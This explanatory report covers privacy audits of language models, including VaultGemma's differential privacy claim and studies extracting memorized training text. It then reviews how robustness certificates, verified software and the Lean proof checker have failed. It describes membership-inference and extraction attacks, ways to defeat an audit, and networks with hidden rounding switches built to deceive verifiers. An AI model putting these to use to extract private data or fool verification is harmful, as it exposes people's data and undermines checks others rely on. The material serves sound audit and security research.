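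The comparison can also be misleading because researchers usually have no unseen text of the same kind as the training text, as Rossi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*. If the training passages come from books published before 2020 and the unseen ones from books published after 2023, an attacker can often tell them apart by vocabulary and topic without using the model. An audit that ignored this would report leakage even in a model that had learned nothing from either group.

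*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such differences. It trains a separate classifier to estimate, from the text alone, how likely each passage is to be training data. The audit keeps the attacker's guess about a passage if the estimate is 50%, and discards guesses more often the further the estimate is from 50%. At 80% it keeps one guess in four, and at 99% one in 99. If the classifier's estimates are good, any attacker success beyond what the stated epsilon allows must come from the model.

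One test of this method used a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, with generated text as the unseen passages. After 150 passes over the data, the uncorrected audit gave a μ of 1.86, which corresponds to a 32% true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. With the most cautious of six classifiers, the corrected μ was 0.67, or a true positive rate of about 5% at the same false positive rate, so skipping the correction would have greatly overstated what the audit had established.

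In another test, they compared Enron emails from Pythia's training data with emails from a collection used in spam research. The classifiers could distinguish the two collections almost perfectly, so nearly all the guesses gave no evidence of leakage, and the corrected lower limit was zero. Pythia does memorize Enron emails, as Hayes and colleagues showed by extracting them, so the zero means only that this comparison could not measure the leakage.

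Errors can also make leakage look too small. If the unseen passages are near-duplicates of training passages, the model will respond similarly to both, and the audit may find nothing even though the model has memorized a great deal. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues give the example of consecutive wildlife-camera pictures of the same animal, which can end up in both the training and unseen sets. A developer who knows in advance which passages an auditor will use as unseen text could also defeat the audit by training on them.

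If the classifier misses a difference between the two groups, the correction is incomplete and the audit still overstates the leakage. No test can prove that the classifier has missed nothing, so Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues recommend publishing it for others to challenge.

Rossi and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using random strings that already occur in training data, such as cryptographic hashes, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and shortened web addresses. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format, and no one can tell from a string's form whether it was in the training data. This gives the auditor a fair comparison for a model that someone else has already trained. But the result applies to random strings, and a model may memorize a patient's letter more or less easily than a hash.

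### Better canaries for language models

A developer who controls the training can plant canaries and hold out matching ones, which makes the comparison fair from the start. It is difficult, however, to find text that leaves a strong trace. Auditors of image models often use a blank or mislabeled picture, but the equivalent for text is less obvious. *The Last Iterate Advantage* used an improvised solution for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, which the researchers privately fine-tuned on a collection of chats. Their canaries were tokens that are in the model's tokenizer but never occur in the chats.

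*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda et al., 2025) introduced canaries that are easier to memorize. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew et al., 2026) describes them as pairs of rare tokens that never occur next to each other in the fine-tuning data. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the new canaries raised the true positive rate from 4.2% to 49.6% at a false positive rate of 1%. Changing only the canaries therefore raised the epsilon implied by the raw ratio of true to false positive rates from 1.4 to 3.9.

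Panda and colleagues measured an empirical epsilon of about 1 for a model with a stated epsilon of 4. To their knowledge, this was the first audit to detect meaningful leakage from large language model training without comparison models, inserted gradients or access to every training step.

In June 2026, Mitchell and colleagues objected that token pairs like these could not occur in real user data. They have a language model write the canaries instead. For an audit with the Enron emails, they prompted the model for a realistic internal email from a large American energy company around the year 2000. They sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, so the emails were strange but usually still resembled language. Because the prompt uses only general knowledge about the data, the canaries reveal nothing private, and a developer can read them or repeat them to test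 group privacy.

One audit fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails and 3,000 canaries, which are texts planted to test for memorization, and held out another 3,000 for comparison. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The attack scored each canary by how much its log probability increased during fine-tuning. When each canary occurred ten times, the attack perfectly distinguished the strangest generated emails from those held out. Canaries made of completely random tokens worked less well, apparently because LoRA has too little capacity to memorize them. More ordinary emails worked best for recovering the end of a canary from its beginning.

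This model had no privacy guarantee, so the audit measured its leakage but had no claim to test. Mitchell and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, using DP-SGD with very little noise. Each canary appeared once in the training data. The proof gave a μ of about 13,000, which puts practically no limit on leakage. Several of the older kinds of canary, including random tokens, token pairs and invented personal details, still gave a μ below 1.35, the level at which an attacker with a 25% false positive rate has a 75% true positive rate. Only some of the generated emails gave a μ above that level. An auditor who used only the older kinds would have found no cause for concern, even though the model had practically no proven protection.

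They also audited synthetic text. They had the larger fine-tuned model write 100,000 synthetic emails, trained a second model on these, and tested whether it gave higher probabilities to the canaries the first model had seen. It often did, even though the second model had never trained on the canaries. The signal was much weaker than in the first model, so releasing only the synthetic emails gave some protection. An attacker could still partly reconstruct some canaries, so a developer who generates text without a privacy guarantee can't assume it is safe to publish.

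### Two readings of a low result

If a model has a stated epsilon of 4 and an audit measures 1, the proof may overestimate the leakage, or the attack may be too weak to detect all of it.

For an attacker who sees every training step, the privacy accountant's proven epsilon overstates leakage only slightly. Nasr and colleagues measured an epsilon of 7.09 on an ordinary photo dataset, against a stated 8. An earlier audit with the same access and the same stated epsilon measured less than 1 because its method was weak.

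It is less clear how pessimistic the proof is for an attacker who sees only the finished model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro mention an audit that found a significant gap in this setting even though the auditor could insert gradients. This suggests that keeping the intermediate versions secret gives real protection. But they cite research showing that the gap can disappear for some loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces). It is not known whether it disappears for realistic models and data.

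The history of these audits is a reason for caution. At a stated epsilon of 10, the result for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.69 to 4.96 when Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose worse starting parameters. They note that this matters in practice because developers often start private fine-tuning from a model that someone else has trained. Panda's and Mitchell's results show that audits of language models depend heavily on the choice of canary. Researchers have also had less time to improve language model audits than audits of image classifiers.

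A low empirical epsilon is therefore useful evidence about leakage under known attacks, and it may justify choosing one model over another that leaks more under the same test. But it doesn't justify replacing the stated epsilon of 4 with the measured 1, because a better attack may come later and the developer can't add noise to a model that is already public.

### Why no audit proves privacy

An audit tests a few pairs of neighbouring datasets with one attack, while the guarantee has to hold for all pairs and all attacks. The 95% confidence applies only to the error rates of that attack. More training runs make the measurement more precise but do not extend it to other pairs or attacks.

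Rare failures are especially hard to find. A program might work perfectly except that it publishes all its training data once in a million runs. This violates any guarantee with a delta of 10^-10, but an auditor who trains 2,000 models has only about a 0.2% chance of seeing the failure.

Annamalai and colleagues write that if an auditor fails to refute a privacy claim, users "can be assured that the implementation satisfies the DP guarantees" at some level of confidence. This is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their own warning that an audit is not very useful for finding bugs if it would pass a program that leaks twice as much as claimed. Mitchell and colleagues describe a good audit result more accurately as "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for calling a model private.

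The value of a passed audit depends on which errors it would have caught. Nasr and colleagues tested their audit by deliberately adding too little noise for the claimed epsilon of 1.27. The Gaussian calculation detected the error when the true epsilon was 1.57, while the older calculations still missed it at 2.17. Developers could include such a test when they publish an audit. Annamalai and colleagues propose an "auditing card" that lists the guarantee tested, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the sampling scheme, what the attacker could see and change, and the confidence level. Several important audits don't specify which neighbouring datasets they compared.

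## All the checks applied to one model: VaultGemma

VaultGemma is the best public model for trying the preceding checks because Google released its parameters, an exact privacy claim and many details of the training run, and outsiders have since tested how much text it reproduces. Google detected no memorization, but researchers at the University of Illinois then got the model to complete about 1,100 passages word for word.

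### The claim and its unit

Google claims an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10^-10 for one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 760 words. In the technical report, Sinha, McKenna and their colleagues define neighbouring datasets by the zero-out relation.

Google's software packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. An email that occurs once will usually have the full protection of the stated epsilon, but a ten-page medical report would fill about five sequences and so have weaker protection. In the announcement, Sinha and McKenna write that user-level privacy would be better where data clearly map to users.

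VaultGemma's delta is not especially small for such a large training set. The 13 trillion training tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences (N), so 1/N is about 0.8 × 10^-10, and delta is slightly above that. Dwork and Roth call deltas in this range "very dangerous" because they allow a mechanism to publish a few whole records at random. DP-SGD doesn't do this, because with Gaussian noise larger privacy losses become steadily rarer. Google could remove the doubt about delta by publishing the whole privacy curve.

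### Copies count as separate units

Google built the training data by sampling documents from many collections, giving more weight to the better ones. The same document could appear up to seven times, though documents from most collections appeared fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

Google publishes only the first row of the table below. The other rows follow from the general group privacy formula. The last column again assumes a nine-digit number that a model trained without it would print once in a billion tries.

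| Sequences containing the number | Epsilon | Delta | Highest chance of printing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10^-10 | 7.5 in a billion |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 × 10^-9 | 56 in a billion |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 × 10^-6 | 24 in a million |
| 7 | 14 | 1.3 × 10^-4 | 0.13% |
| 12 | 24 | over 1 | no limit |

These limits are loose. For example, adding up the formula's terms exactly lowers the delta for seven copies to about 2 × 10^-5. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that when delta is zero, no algorithm can leak as much from two or more copies as the multiplied epsilon allows. They measure leakage by how much training on a passage can raise a model's probability of completing it. For seven copies at an epsilon of 2, the maximum increase is 99.9998 percentage points if epsilon is multiplied and 99.94 under their exact formula, so the correction makes no practical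 difference here. The accountant that Charles and colleagues designed for DP-SGD would probably give a much smaller epsilon, but Google has not published that figure.

Che and colleagues also calculate how hard a secret must be to guess for a guarantee to protect it. To keep an attacker's chance of extracting a random secret with one guess below 1%, the secret needs about 740 equally likely values at an epsilon of 2, and about 120 million at an epsilon of 14. A nine-digit number has enough possible values to meet both thresholds, but a diagnosis would usually have too few to meet either.

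### Text that other developers add

The guarantee covers all of VaultGemma's pretraining except the ordinary tokenizer and the learning-rate trial runs. It doesn't cover later fine-tuning. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned VaultGemma and three ordinary models on 75,000 examples plus 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers, which they repeated up to 50 times. They then prompted each model with the text that preceded a planted detail.

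After fine-tuning without privacy, VaultGemma revealed 6.3% of the details that occurred 20 times and 45.8% of those that occurred 50 times. The other models revealed details after less repetition, and Gemma 3 1B revealed 61.7% of those that occurred 50 times. In its model card, Google suggests fine-tuning VaultGemma on sensitive data in fields such as healthcare. A hospital that did this would need a separate privacy guarantee for its own data.

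When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 5, they extracted none of the details, even with ten attempts at each. The guarantee can't explain this for the most repeated details, because it covers one example at a time and the group privacy formula gives no limit for four or more copies. One reason may be that VaultGemma learned much less. Its accuracy at sorting news into four topics fell from 89% to 48%. On a three-answer test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 54% to 32%, no better than guessing.

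### Whether the training run matches the proof

Google formed its batches by truncated Poisson subsampling, which Chua and colleagues designed to make training fit the usual proof. It had started with uniform batches but switched to get a stronger guarantee from the same noise. If the data fill 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch and takes part in about four of the 100,000 steps. If the privacy gained from random sampling were not counted, four uses with a noise multiplier of 0.61 would give an epsilon of about 25 instead of 2.

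Truncation barely weakens the privacy guarantee here. The hardware settings in the technical report imply a maximum batch of 524,288 sequences (2,048 chips, each processing four sequences at a time in 64 rounds), nearly nine standard deviations above the expected batch of 517,989. By the formula for truncated batches, the possibility of an overflow adds about 10^-12 to delta, or 1% of the published value.

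A mistake in the noise would be harder to notice. Google computed each update in 64 parts and added independent noise to every part. The standard deviation of the combined noise grows with the square root of the number of parts, so each part needs an eighth of the total standard deviation. A programmer who gave each part a 64th would make the total noise eight times too small, and the model would probably perform better. Sinha, McKenna and their colleagues write that they calibrated the noise properly. They took the clipping and noise functions from JAX-Privacy, which passed Cebere and colleagues' tests, but those tests didn't include VaultGemma's own training program.

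### What the guarantee cost

The technical report compares VaultGemma with the largest GPT-2, from 2019, and with a newer ordinary model, Gemma 3 1B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
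| Easier school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

On harder science questions, most of which have four possible answers, VaultGemma scored 26.5%, barely better than guessing, while Gemma 3 1B scored 38.3%. The loss was largest in general knowledge, as expected when training limits what a model can learn from a few sequences. Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the older data and design of Gemma 2.

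*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* measured the loss of knowledge in another way, by having several models write encyclopedia articles and using another language model to check their claims. In articles on scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although the original articles appeared after its training. VaultGemma often wrote false claims in place of facts it hadn't learned, which matters for the medical uses that make privacy attractive.

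### Two memorization tests

Google ran the standard extraction test on about a million passages from the training data, spread evenly across the source collections. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, either exactly or with up to 10% of the tokens changed. The same test detected memorization in every ordinary Gemma model, so it can find some leakage, and the difference is evidence that private training helped.

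Finding no memorized sequences in a simple random sample of a million would still be compatible with a true rate of up to three in a million, or about 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences. A random sample also contains few of the heavily repeated passages that are most likely to leak. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues therefore chose their test passages by how often they were repeated. Google writes in the model card that its result "strongly validates" DP-SGD as a way to prevent the retention of individual examples, but one extraction test on mostly unrepeated text can't establish that much.

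Diwan and colleagues deliberately chose repeated text. They started with 15,000 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. They left out passages that only repeat the same few tokens and passages whose opening has more than one continuation. After converting the text to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460 passages.

| Model | Exact, one attempt | Up to 10% changed, one attempt | Exact, five attempts |
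|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

When they required 75 matching tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still completed 4.3% of the passages and Gemma 2 2B completed 7.8%.

Both sets of results can be true because Google measured how often a typical passage leaks, while Diwan and colleagues measured it for the passages most likely to leak. Neither result contradicts an epsilon of 2. A passage that appears in five documents, each sampled seven times by Google, would be in at least 35 sequences, and the formula gives no limit for a passage in 12 or more.

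If the completed passages had occurred in only a few training sequences, however, they would be strong evidence against the guarantee. In one example, VaultGemma correctly completed a cryptographic hash from its first half. A hash looks random, so the model must have memorized it. If the hash had been in just five training sequences, the guarantee would have limited the chance of this to about two in a million, and the stated epsilon would very probably be wrong. But programmers copy the hashes of popular software from one web page to another, so this one may have been in thousands of sequences, and only Google can count them.

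### How much the Illinois study shows

The hash is good evidence that VaultGemma memorized something. The 7.6% figure is harder to interpret. The benchmark uses text that an older model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, could already complete exactly, according to a copy of its description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how much of all repeated text VaultGemma would reproduce. It is also unclear how many of the passages VaultGemma was trained on, because Google describes the training data only as web documents, code and science articles, and hasn't said whether they include the Pile.

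Diwan and colleagues had no matched passages from outside the training data, so they couldn't measure how many completions were ordinary predictions. An older test by Carlini and colleagues gives a rough idea. They tested GPT-2, which did not train on the Pile, on a sample with many repeated Pile passages. It completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while GPT-Neo 1.3B completed 40%. If that 6% applied here, most of VaultGemma's completions could be produced without memorization.

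The other comparison is closer because it uses the same benchmark, which leaves out much of the trivial text. Wizwand's *Training Data Extraction on The Pile (train)*, a table of published results, lists 1.9% for GPT-2 1.5B and 45% for GPT-Neo 1.3B. The figures appear to come from *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (2023), which tested 1,000 of the benchmark's passages at a time. By this comparison, VaultGemma memorized a good part of what it completed. However, GPT-2 is a poor control because it may have seen some of the same text elsewhere on the web.

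The comparison with Gemma 2 2B doesn't isolate the effect of privacy either. Diwan and colleagues attribute VaultGemma's 30% lower rate to DP-SGD, but Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large. In Carlini and colleagues' tests of GPT-Neo models, a tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of completed passages, or almost six points per doubling, which is more than the 3.3-point gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size to VaultGemma and also completed more passages, but it trained on different data.

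Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 simple prompts that asked for contact details, and two of the answers matched real people. In one, the model produced the name, employer and working email address of a council employee. They confirmed only that the phone number had the right country code. Many employers build email addresses from names by a fixed pattern, so a model that combines a common name with a large employer will sometimes produce a real address by chance. Diwan and colleagues say that these matches are not calibrated evidence of memorization.

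The 1% rate means little in any case. The test filled six templates with ten first names, which makes at most 60 different prompts, and it used greedy decoding, so many of the 200 answers were repeats. Even if VaultGemma did learn the details in training, they were public and may have appeared in many sequences.

### What outsiders cannot check

Google does not appear to have replied to the Illinois study. Dreben's May 2026 commentary, *Two numbers from VaultGemma*, also concludes that neither result refutes the guarantee. He proposes that developers commit, before releasing a model, to the tests they would accept as evidence about leakage. This would make it harder for either side to choose a convenient test afterwards. But even with a fixed protocol, an extraction test wouldn't produce a lower bound on epsilon.

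In a companion note, *VaultGemma receipt completion under the pre-registration proposal*, Dreben lists what an expert would need in order to check the privacy calculation and can't find in Google's public documents:

- the clipping limit
- the number by which the program divides the noisy sum
- the exact sampling probability
- the version of the accounting software

The note also calls for a fixed identifier for the released model and an exact record of what each test examined, so that later results can be compared. The clipping limit matters least, because epsilon depends on the ratio of the noise to that limit. The divisor matters more, because dividing by the number of real sequences in each batch would need a different proof.

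These details would only let an outsider repeat the calculation. An outsider would need the training program to check whether Google divided the noise correctly among the 64 parts, and something like Gboard's public log and protected processors to confirm that this program produced the released model. It is also too late for an audit with planted canaries, and Google's technical report doesn't describe one.

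## How other formal guarantees about software and neural networks have held up

Outsiders can't determine whether VaultGemma's epsilon is right, partly because they can't inspect the training program. Many other systems with formal proofs are open to inspection, including image classifiers, compression software, cryptographic libraries and the programs that check proofs. When one of their guarantees failed, people could usually find out whether the proof was wrong or relied on a false assumption.

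### Proving that small changes can't fool a classifier

An image classifier can mistake a 7 for a 2 after changes too small for a person to notice. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size alters the classification of one particular image. A common measure of size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, with pixel values ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

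One way to obtain a certificate is to limit how fast the classifier's scores can change. Suppose an image's score for 7 is 2 points above the next highest score, and a change of size 1 to the image can narrow this lead by at most 5 points. A change of size 0.3 then narrows it by at most 1.5 points, so the answer is still 7. The limit of 5 points per unit of change is a Lipschitz constant. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that this check takes milliseconds per image.

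Randomized smoothing treats the classifier as a black box. The program adds Gaussian noise to the image thousands of times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, much as one record barely alters the output of a differentially private algorithm, and one early version of the proof used differential privacy. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the certified size for the best-performing version as

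r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the function that privacy auditors use to calculate μ. With a σ of 0.5, a p₁ of 99% and a p₂ of 1%, the certified size is about 1.16.

Because the program estimates these probabilities from a sample, a certificate can be wrong by chance. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and says even that is too high for security-critical uses. Smoothing is also slow. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) mentions tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per image. It also says the technique was designed for classification, so it doesn't carry over directly to a model that writes text.

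Certificates cover only small changes. For MNIST digits, Murray uses a standard limit of 0.3, which allows each of the 784 pixels to change by less than 3 brightness levels out of 255 if the change is spread evenly. For CIFAR-10 photos the limit is 0.141, enough to change about 1,290 of a photo's 3,072 colour values by one level each. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, and a sticker on a road sign is a far larger change. Even with the smaller limit, and ignoring rounding, Murray's certifier could show only 36% of the CIFAR-10 test photos to be both correctly classified and robust.

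### Rounding errors inside the certified range

Most of these proofs treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. The same mismatch affects the noise that private algorithms add.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make certificates false. They tested 32 digits and 32 photos that a verifier had certified on five standard implementations of the same network, for 320 cases. They dimmed each image until the verifier only just certified it, then searched for a nearby image that the network classified differently, and found one in 82 cases. One implementation failed in 8 of its 64 cases and another, built for speed, in 32, so whether a certificate holds can depend on which implementation runs the network.

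Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found violations of robustness certificates issued for unaltered test images. They changed 9,671 images just enough to make an ordinary digit classifier misclassify them, then used a verifier to check whether the classifier was robust to changes of that size to the original images. It never was, but the verifier issued a certificate in 1,531 cases (15.8%).

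That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because the ordinary software that measured the changes also made rounding errors. For simpler, linear classifiers, Jin and colleagues also used a measurement that could not underestimate the size of a change. The highest success rate on MNIST then fell from 23% to 0.16%, which is still above the 0% that a guarantee with no exceptions should give.

Subtracting a small safety margin from the certified size doesn't reliably correct for rounding error, because the error grows with the number of operations and depends on the data. Jin and colleagues report that it is easy to construct a classifier for which a margin of 0.1 is too small. They instead replace every number in the calculation with an interval that must contain the exact value, and certify only the lower end of the resulting interval. With this repair, their attack on random linear classifiers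 never succeeded.

Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding in the certifier's own calculations, but the network may still run on a machine that rounds differently. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with a hidden switch triggered by such differences. One network used the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which evaluates to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. It classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another network's switch depended on the order of additions. On the same graphics processor, its accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the batch size changed from 1 to 10.

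Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and all eight missed the switch for precision. All eight also missed the hardest of the three switches for the order of additions, although that switch never turned on in any environment the researchers tried. They offer no fix, and they expect that a sound verifier would have to make strong assumptions about the machine on which the network will run.

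Murray tested a certifier that should have been especially reliable. Tobler and colleagues had formally verified its code, it calculates with exact fractions, and it errs on the side of caution by overestimating how sensitive a network is. Murray still found false certificates, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6 in size. For input changes of the standard sizes, a search among ordinary test images found no false certificates for any of three normally trained networks.

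Murray then altered the networks by adding a large constant, a million for the MNIST network, to values in a late layer and cancelling it in the next. In exact arithmetic this would change almost nothing, but rounding produces errors in proportion to the constant, and they remain after it cancels. The MNIST network's accuracy hardly changed, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false, as were 7.9% of those for the CIFAR-10 network. Rounding therefore seems to matter little unless the network's supplier wants to deceive the certifier.

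Murray's repair also requires the classifier's lead to exceed a proven limit on rounding error for every image within the certified range. On MNIST, this lowers the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified from 95.4% to 95.3%. On CIFAR-10, the share falls from 36.0% to 27.5%, even with extra measurements before deployment. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that issues the certificates is separate and unverified.

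The repair certifies nothing at 16-bit precision, which developers often use for large models. *LipNeXt* has extended certification to image models with a billion parameters, but Murray tested rounding-safe certification only on much smaller networks. As of 2026, no certificate for a very large model appears to account for rounding.

### A verified compression program

Conventional software is easier to verify than a neural network because programmers can usually state what it should do. A recent example of verified software is lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original.

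*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test from April 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had an AI agent look for flaws. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program 105,823,818 times on deliberately malformed and varied input. It found no memory errors in the application code but found two flaws elsewhere.

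One bug was in the code that reads archive files, which had not been proved correct. This code didn't check the size listed for an archive's contents, so a 156-byte file could make the program request an impossible amount of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime calculated 24 + n. For the largest possible n, this sum wraps around to 23, so the program reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more data than they could hold. Every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works, so no theorem about lean-zip could have exposed this bug.

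The post's title is therefore a little unfair, since neither flaw contradicted a theorem. The theorems are also only partly responsible for the clean result in the application code, because Lean's design rules out many memory errors in any program. The 105 million runs without a failure are strong evidence but not a proof.

Earlier tests of verified software found a similar pattern. According to the post, Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a verified compiler, in 2011 and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate several servers. Most of the bugs were where verified code met unverified code, and none were in the protocols themselves.

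### The libcrux dispute

In February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software and the company Cryspen argued publicly about how much verification had achieved for Cryspen's cryptographic library, libcrux. Symbolic Software (2026) reported new flaws in Cryspen's software and accused the company of fixing an earlier bug without telling the public. That bug had made libcrux silently produce wrong results on certain platforms in late 2025. Symbolic Software also asked whether people who verify software promise too much.

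A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that libcrux is a young library, only partly verified, and that its documentation lists what Cryspen has proved about each part. One recent bug was in substitute code for a processor-specific function, and another was in an unverified wrapper around older code. Bhargavan writes that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

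Symbolic Software replied the same day with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*. All three of its examples concern ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Two are errors in the formal definition that the program is supposed to match. For instance, decompressing 0 should give 0, but in one setting the definition gives 832. The third is a lemma (a step in a larger proof) that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

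The program itself decompresses correctly, as Symbolic Software acknowledges, so a proof that it matches the faulty definition should have failed. But the default build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant files without checking them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed these files as fully verified.

None of these three errors is known to have caused a wrong result for any user, so Bhargavan's statement holds for the code that runs. But the code was right because its programmers had written it correctly, and the proof that should have confirmed this had never gone through the checker. Users who relied on the status table had less assurance than it indicated.

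Symbolic Software also complains that Bhargavan's reply leaves out four of the six vulnerabilities reported by then, including two it considers the most dangerous. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which Symbolic Software published with its first findings, has since been rewritten and now lists thirteen vulnerabilities. Nine are in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but also found that the two projects differ greatly in how they document their proofs and check them automatically.

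### Faults in a proof checker

Proofs in Lean depend on its kernel, the program that checks them. A kernel fault is more serious than a mistake in one proof because anyone who gets the kernel to accept one contradiction can then prove any statement.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The file exploited a fault in the kernel and did not refute the conjecture, which holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

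skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation at length. For certain nested data types, the kernel builds a simplified helper type. It left out parameters that the helper type didn't need, and so never checked what they contained. Lean's normal input route catches such errors, which means that someone had to send the definition straight to the kernel to exploit the gap. The developers call this a bug in the program and say that Lean's underlying logic is sound.

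Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026).

The episode also tested the common precaution of running a proof through a second, independently written checker. Kumar's file passed a week-old version of one such checker, nanoda, because of an unrelated fault that had only just been fixed. The false proof needed a different fault in each program, so the second checker still helped, but only for people who had updated it.

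AI systems have found several other faults of this kind. Patrick Hulin discovered one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) report the fix on 22 July. The August notes for version 4.33.0 list more repairs and extra checks. In September, the notes for version 4.34.0 described three more faults that could lead to a contradiction, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models. All three required deliberately constructed input. According to the notes, they matter when someone checks a proof from an untrusted source, but not in a project that only processes its own code.

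The security company Trail of Bits found a different sort of fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text. Given a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole original. A proof that used both versions could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and use that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

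Trail of Bits stresses that the problem was not in the kernel. Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof, and the list for this one includes an extra entry for trust in the compiler, so a careful reader would have had a warning. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch between the two versions within five days.

### Where the failures lay

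The table sorts the main failures by what went wrong. The trusted computing base is everything a proof assumes to be correct, such as the compiler, the runtime and the proof checker.

| Location | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | lean-zip, archive reader | Nobody had stated or proved how it should handle false sizes |
| Specification | libcrux, ML-KEM | Two formal definitions differed from the official standard |
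| Assumptions | Certified classifiers | The proofs assumed exact arithmetic, but the networks round |
| Trusted computing base | Certified classifiers | Some verifiers made rounding errors of their own |
| Trusted computing base | lean-zip, Lean runtime | A size calculation wrapped around |
| Trusted computing base | Lean kernel | The checker skipped parts of a definition |
| Trusted computing base | Lean compiler, text function | Compiled code disagreed with the logical definition |
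| Trusted computing base | libcrux, substitute code | Unverified code gave wrong results on some platforms |
| The proof itself | libcrux, 12-bit lemma | The lemma was false, and the build skipped the check |

Only one proof contained a false step, and no machine had checked that step. Privacy proofs for language models are usually not machine-checked either, which helps explain how a published design came to use the wrong sensitivity for embedding aggregation.

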